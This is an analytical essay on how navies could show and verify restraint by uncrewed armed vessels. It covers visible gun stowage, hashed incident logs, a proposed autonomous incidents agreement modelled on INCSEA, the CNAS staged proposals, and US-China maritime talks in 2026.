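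The ownership of an uncrewed vessel can be hard to establish. In 2026, a Chinese guided-missile destroyer encountered a Lightfish, a small uncrewed vessel, near the Philippines during a long Pacific crossing (Rogoway, 2026, *Chinese Destroyer's Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement*). The Lightfish belonged to Seasats, a Californian company. A destroyer's crew cannot tell from the hull whether such a craft is working for its owner or for the US Navy, which has used contractors' uncrewed vessels in the Persian Gulf.

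Most encounter restraints concern things a foreign crew can observe, such as the direction of a gun, the pattern of a radar signal or the path of an aircraft, but the crew cannot observe the rules for lifting a restraint. A navy can show over many meetings that its vessel keeps the gun raised, but this does not prove that the gun will stay raised when a helicopter dives at the vessel.

### Four kinds of evidence

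A navy can offer a foreign crew several kinds of evidence, which differ in how long they stay true.

| Evidence | What a foreign crew can check | What could mislead them | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed hull | No gun, launcher or rack in sight | Weapons inside a container or the hull | Hours or days, in port |
| Visible stowage | A barrel raised, locked and covered | A lock or cover that releases by remote control | Seconds or minutes |
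| Declared conduct | Whether each pass stays within the published limits | Good behaviour in calm periods only | One software update |
| Incident logs | Whether the released record matches their own | False or missing entries | Not at all, if the navy has already published a fingerprint |

An unarmed vessel offers the best evidence of restraint because its lack of weapons does not depend on software and lasts until it returns to port. Visibly stowed weapons are good evidence that a vessel will not fire in the next few seconds, the period a nearby captain worries about most.

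A declaration of how a vessel will behave becomes convincing only after many meetings. If a foreign navy meets the vessel 30 times in a year and sees no violation, it can rule out only violation rates above about 1 in 10 meetings. Ten navies that each had 30 clean meetings and shared their records could rule out rates above 1 in 100. So that other navies can check the vessel's conduct against the declaration, it should state a limit that a lookout can judge, such as 20 degrees between the gun and any ship. The designer can set the monitor to 25 degrees so that a small disagreement about the angle does not lead to an accusation.

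To help investigators after an incident, the vessel can log its gun angle, radar mode and position every second and calculate a hash of the log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters it. If the vessel publishes the hash every hour, the navy can keep the log secret and still prove later that nobody has edited it. This would have been useful in Japan's radar disputes with South Korea and China. A log that records "navigation mode" without listing frequencies also reveals less than the recordings those governments refused to release. But the hash cannot prove that an entry was accurate when recorded, so investigators would still have to compare the log with the other ship's records.

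Markings are less promising for showing how autonomous a craft is. Horowitz and Scharre discuss paint, lights, flags and radio broadcasts, but warn that "level of autonomy" is a murky idea and that even operators have misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing. An observer who trusts a signal but misunderstands it may be worse off than one who has no signal. The frigate's crew would learn more from a light that means "gun locked" than from one that means "autonomous", and they could check that the gun was locked by looking at the position of the barrel.

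### An autonomous incidents agreement

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on INCSEA and aimed mainly at ships and aircraft. It could be informal and non-binding, but states would need to write it down so that everyone has the same expectations. It would set rules of conduct for autonomous craft, and states would share information about deployments in disputed areas and hold military consultations, possibly with a hotline for incidents as they happen. Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, the old rules for stopping and capturing ships in wartime, which governed captains who were out of contact with their governments for months.

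They argue that the ideal rule is one that a state harms itself by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for instance, gives the enemy a reason to fight to the death. The aiming restraint partly meets this test, since a vessel that points its gun at a frigate may get shot. Rules fail when obeying them is dangerous. Prize law required submarines to surface before stopping a merchant ship, which exposed them to attack, and in the First World War it gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. Navies would probably also abandon a restraint that left an escort unable to protect its convoy.

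Even without an agreement, a state could announce how its autonomous craft will behave. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to announcing which side of the road one will drive on. If every state declared that its craft would shoot only after being shot at, the result could be stable. But each state would have to believe the others, and nobody can check in advance what a machine will do under fire.

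The idea still has support. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* presents such an agreement as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, and suggests building it on the US-China maritime talks. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that the time is right for one because the technology is ready for military use but its final form can still be influenced.

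*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the conditions that make any such agreement feasible: states must be clear about the restraint they want, they must be able to comply and verify compliance, and the number of countries needed must be manageable. Encounter restraints meet these conditions fairly well, except for vague items such as simulated attacks, and an agreement between just two navies would be useful.

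### The CNAS sequence

CNAS recommends three stages, each building on the one before. First, the United States would declare how its uncrewed craft will behave, in coordination with allies and partners that have adopted CUES, such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. The declaration would reserve the right to suspend the measures at any time. Next, Washington and Beijing would negotiate "minimalist" changes through their existing maritime talks. The last stage is a fuller set of measures:

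- working radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft can reach uncrewed ones
- no blinding of an uncrewed craft's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors or its control links
- uncrewed aircraft that fly so as to minimize hazards to others
- no nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft
- a right for either side to exempt its uncrewed craft for as long as required, except from the nuclear rule

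Thomas Shugart, the retired submarine commander who wrote the report, explains the stages further in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024). The declaration would extend American compliance with CUES and the 2014 and 2015 US-China memorandums to uncrewed vessels and aircraft. The minimal amendment would write the same extension into the agreements, and both sides would promise to follow existing international guidance as far as practicable. The fuller measures could also include a signal that a craft has "gone rogue" and areas where uncrewed craft would operate unarmed. The two sides are unlikely to agree on permanent areas, so either could instead announce a temporary one during a crisis.

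Shugart finds that the 2014 memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed warships, and that its rules on lights and lasers protect people but not sensors. If a frigate dazzles the patrol vessel's cameras and jams its radar, the vessel can no longer locate the frigate to keep its gun pointed away from it. A ban on blinding sensors would therefore help the frigate's crew as well as the vessel's owner.

A government that has the right to suspend the measures openly has less reason to break them secretly, and other navies learn from an open suspension that they can no longer rely on the measures. But a suspension in a crisis, like a command-wide release, may look like preparation for an attack. A notice period would reduce that danger, although a government that expects an attack within hours would probably not wait for the period to end.

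### The tabletop exercise

CNAS tested the options in a tabletop exercise, a discussion game in which experts play out a crisis. Founders Pledge, whose fund paid for the project with a $100,000 grant, says in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* that the workshop brought together AI companies, governments, militaries and scholars. One participant believed that people spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before.

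Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a game set six years in the future. China was pressing into disputed waters and airspace in the South China Sea, and the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides deployed large numbers of uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the new rules even if China refused them, or accepted and then ignored them.

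Shugart gave Breaking Defense several reasons. The United States would lose little, because it would probably program its craft that way anyway. A public declaration would pressure Beijing and let Washington frame the debate. And there would be fewer accidents if one side's machines behaved predictably than if neither side's did, just as a careful driver has fewer crashes even among reckless ones.

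The exercise also suggested that the measures might fail in a full crisis, when both governments may want to use uncrewed craft to pressure each other without killing anyone. A single game can show what informed people find plausible, but not how Chinese commanders would act. The argument about accidents is stronger than the game because it holds whatever China does. The argument about pressure is weaker, and Shugart acknowledges that an American declaration might make China more suspicious.

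### Would a published restraint help an opponent?

A rival could exploit a declared restraint by crowding the vessel's gun with boats, but it would discover the restraint anyway after provoking the vessel for a few afternoons. It would gain much more from learning how long an operator takes to answer or what triggers an automatic release. The navy should therefore publish the restraint and keep the release rules secret.

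A navy could also vary the vessel's reactions at random, for example by having it turn away from an approaching boat at a different distance each time. This would slow probing but make the vessel harder for honest crews to predict. Randomness is better suited to responding to an attack than to ordinary encounters.

### Would a violation look more like an attack?

Restraints on aiming guns make an aimed gun a stronger sign of attack. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 is a real attack that begins with an aimed gun. If peaceful vessels also aim at other ships in one encounter out of 20, those 100,000 encounters include about 5,000 harmless cases of aiming, and a captain who sees a gun pointed at his ship has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being under attack. If restraints cut the harmless cases to one encounter in 10,000, about ten remain, and the chance rises to about 1 in 11.

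Harmless aiming is now 500 times rarer, but each case of aiming is about 450 times more likely to mean an attack. If captains fired in strict proportion to that likelihood, the number of mistaken shots would hardly fall. The captains would recognise a real attack far more often, which would help the frigate but not a malfunctioning patrol vessel.

Captains probably do not react in strict proportion, and many would still hold fire at 1 in 11 if they had any other evidence. If the vessel's gun enters the cone, the vessel can provide that evidence by turning the barrel away within a second or two and broadcasting that it has a fault. An attacker could fake the message, but to copy the whole response he would also have to move his gun off the target. CNAS points out that in a crisis, a government may treat a violation as grounds for escalation, so the owner should also have a way to explain the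 fault to the other side's headquarters within minutes.

### The record of existing agreements

INCSEA reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between the American and Soviet navies but did not end them. CNAS cites Soviet warships that shouldered American ships in the 1980s as an example of an agreement broken after it became inconvenient. In the best-known case, two Soviet ships bumped the cruiser Yorktown and the destroyer Caron off Crimea in February 1988. That case is a less clear example because it happened inside the territorial sea, where INCSEA does not apply. The two governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there, and rules on ship handling could not have settled that dispute.

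The US-China record is worse. American and Chinese forces have had a consultative agreement since 1998 and the memorandum since 2014, but dangerous encounters have continued. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the US destroyer Decatur in the South China Sea, and in June 2023 another crossed close ahead of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. Together with the unsafe intercepts the Pentagon has counted, these cases show that violations are common enough to matter. The violation rate is unknown because neither government publishes how many encounters pass without trouble.

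Agreements also leave out cases that nobody foresaw. Shugart notes that the Russian fighters that brought down the MQ-9 drone in 2023 would have violated INCSEA if the drone had carried a crew. Extending the agreement to uncrewed aircraft would cover such cases.

According to Shugart, Chinese officials seem to raise the perception of risk deliberately, to discourage American operations near China. Beijing may still want restraints on its machines, because a government that wants to frighten a foreign crew also wants to choose the time and place, and an autonomous vessel that aims by mistake takes that choice away. According to CNAS, Chinese military doctrine shows a strong interest in "effective control" of crises, which includes not starting a war by accident. A hard constraint that an officer can lift serves that interest even in a navy that harasses others on purpose.

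### Talks in 2026

American and Chinese officers reviewed the encounter rules in Hawaii in May 2026 and again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed on an agenda for 2027, but China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) says only that they exchanged ideas on topics. None of these accounts mentions uncrewed craft.

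A separate group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The officials discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) quotes a Chinese defence spokesperson as saying the aim was to "avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation". In September the two governments had agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications and to create a channel for incidents involving AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two sides could use such a channel to explain a fault like a gun that swings towards a frigate, if they decide that it covers military machines.

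Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding does little for encounter restraints, because aiming a patrol vessel's gun is hardly a major military action and another navy cannot check whether a human took part in a decision. A declaration that the two presidents issued with Vladimir Putin the same day promised dialogue on nuclear risks but contained no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

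CNAS reports that Chinese experts tend to think inspections favor the stronger side, expect trust to come before verification, and prefer multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones. Commitments about visible conduct fit these preferences better than most, because nobody has to board a ship or inspect its software. The navies that adopted CUES could agree to extend it to uncrewed vessels, and each could then watch the others' craft from its own ships. There is also some interest in such commitments within the Chinese military. Horowitz and Scharre cite a 2020 article in which Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, called for confidence-building measures on military AI and used INCSEA as his example.

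Civilian regulators have moved faster than navies. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships that took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. The code is voluntary and applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, so it does not restrict a warship's use of its guns or radar.
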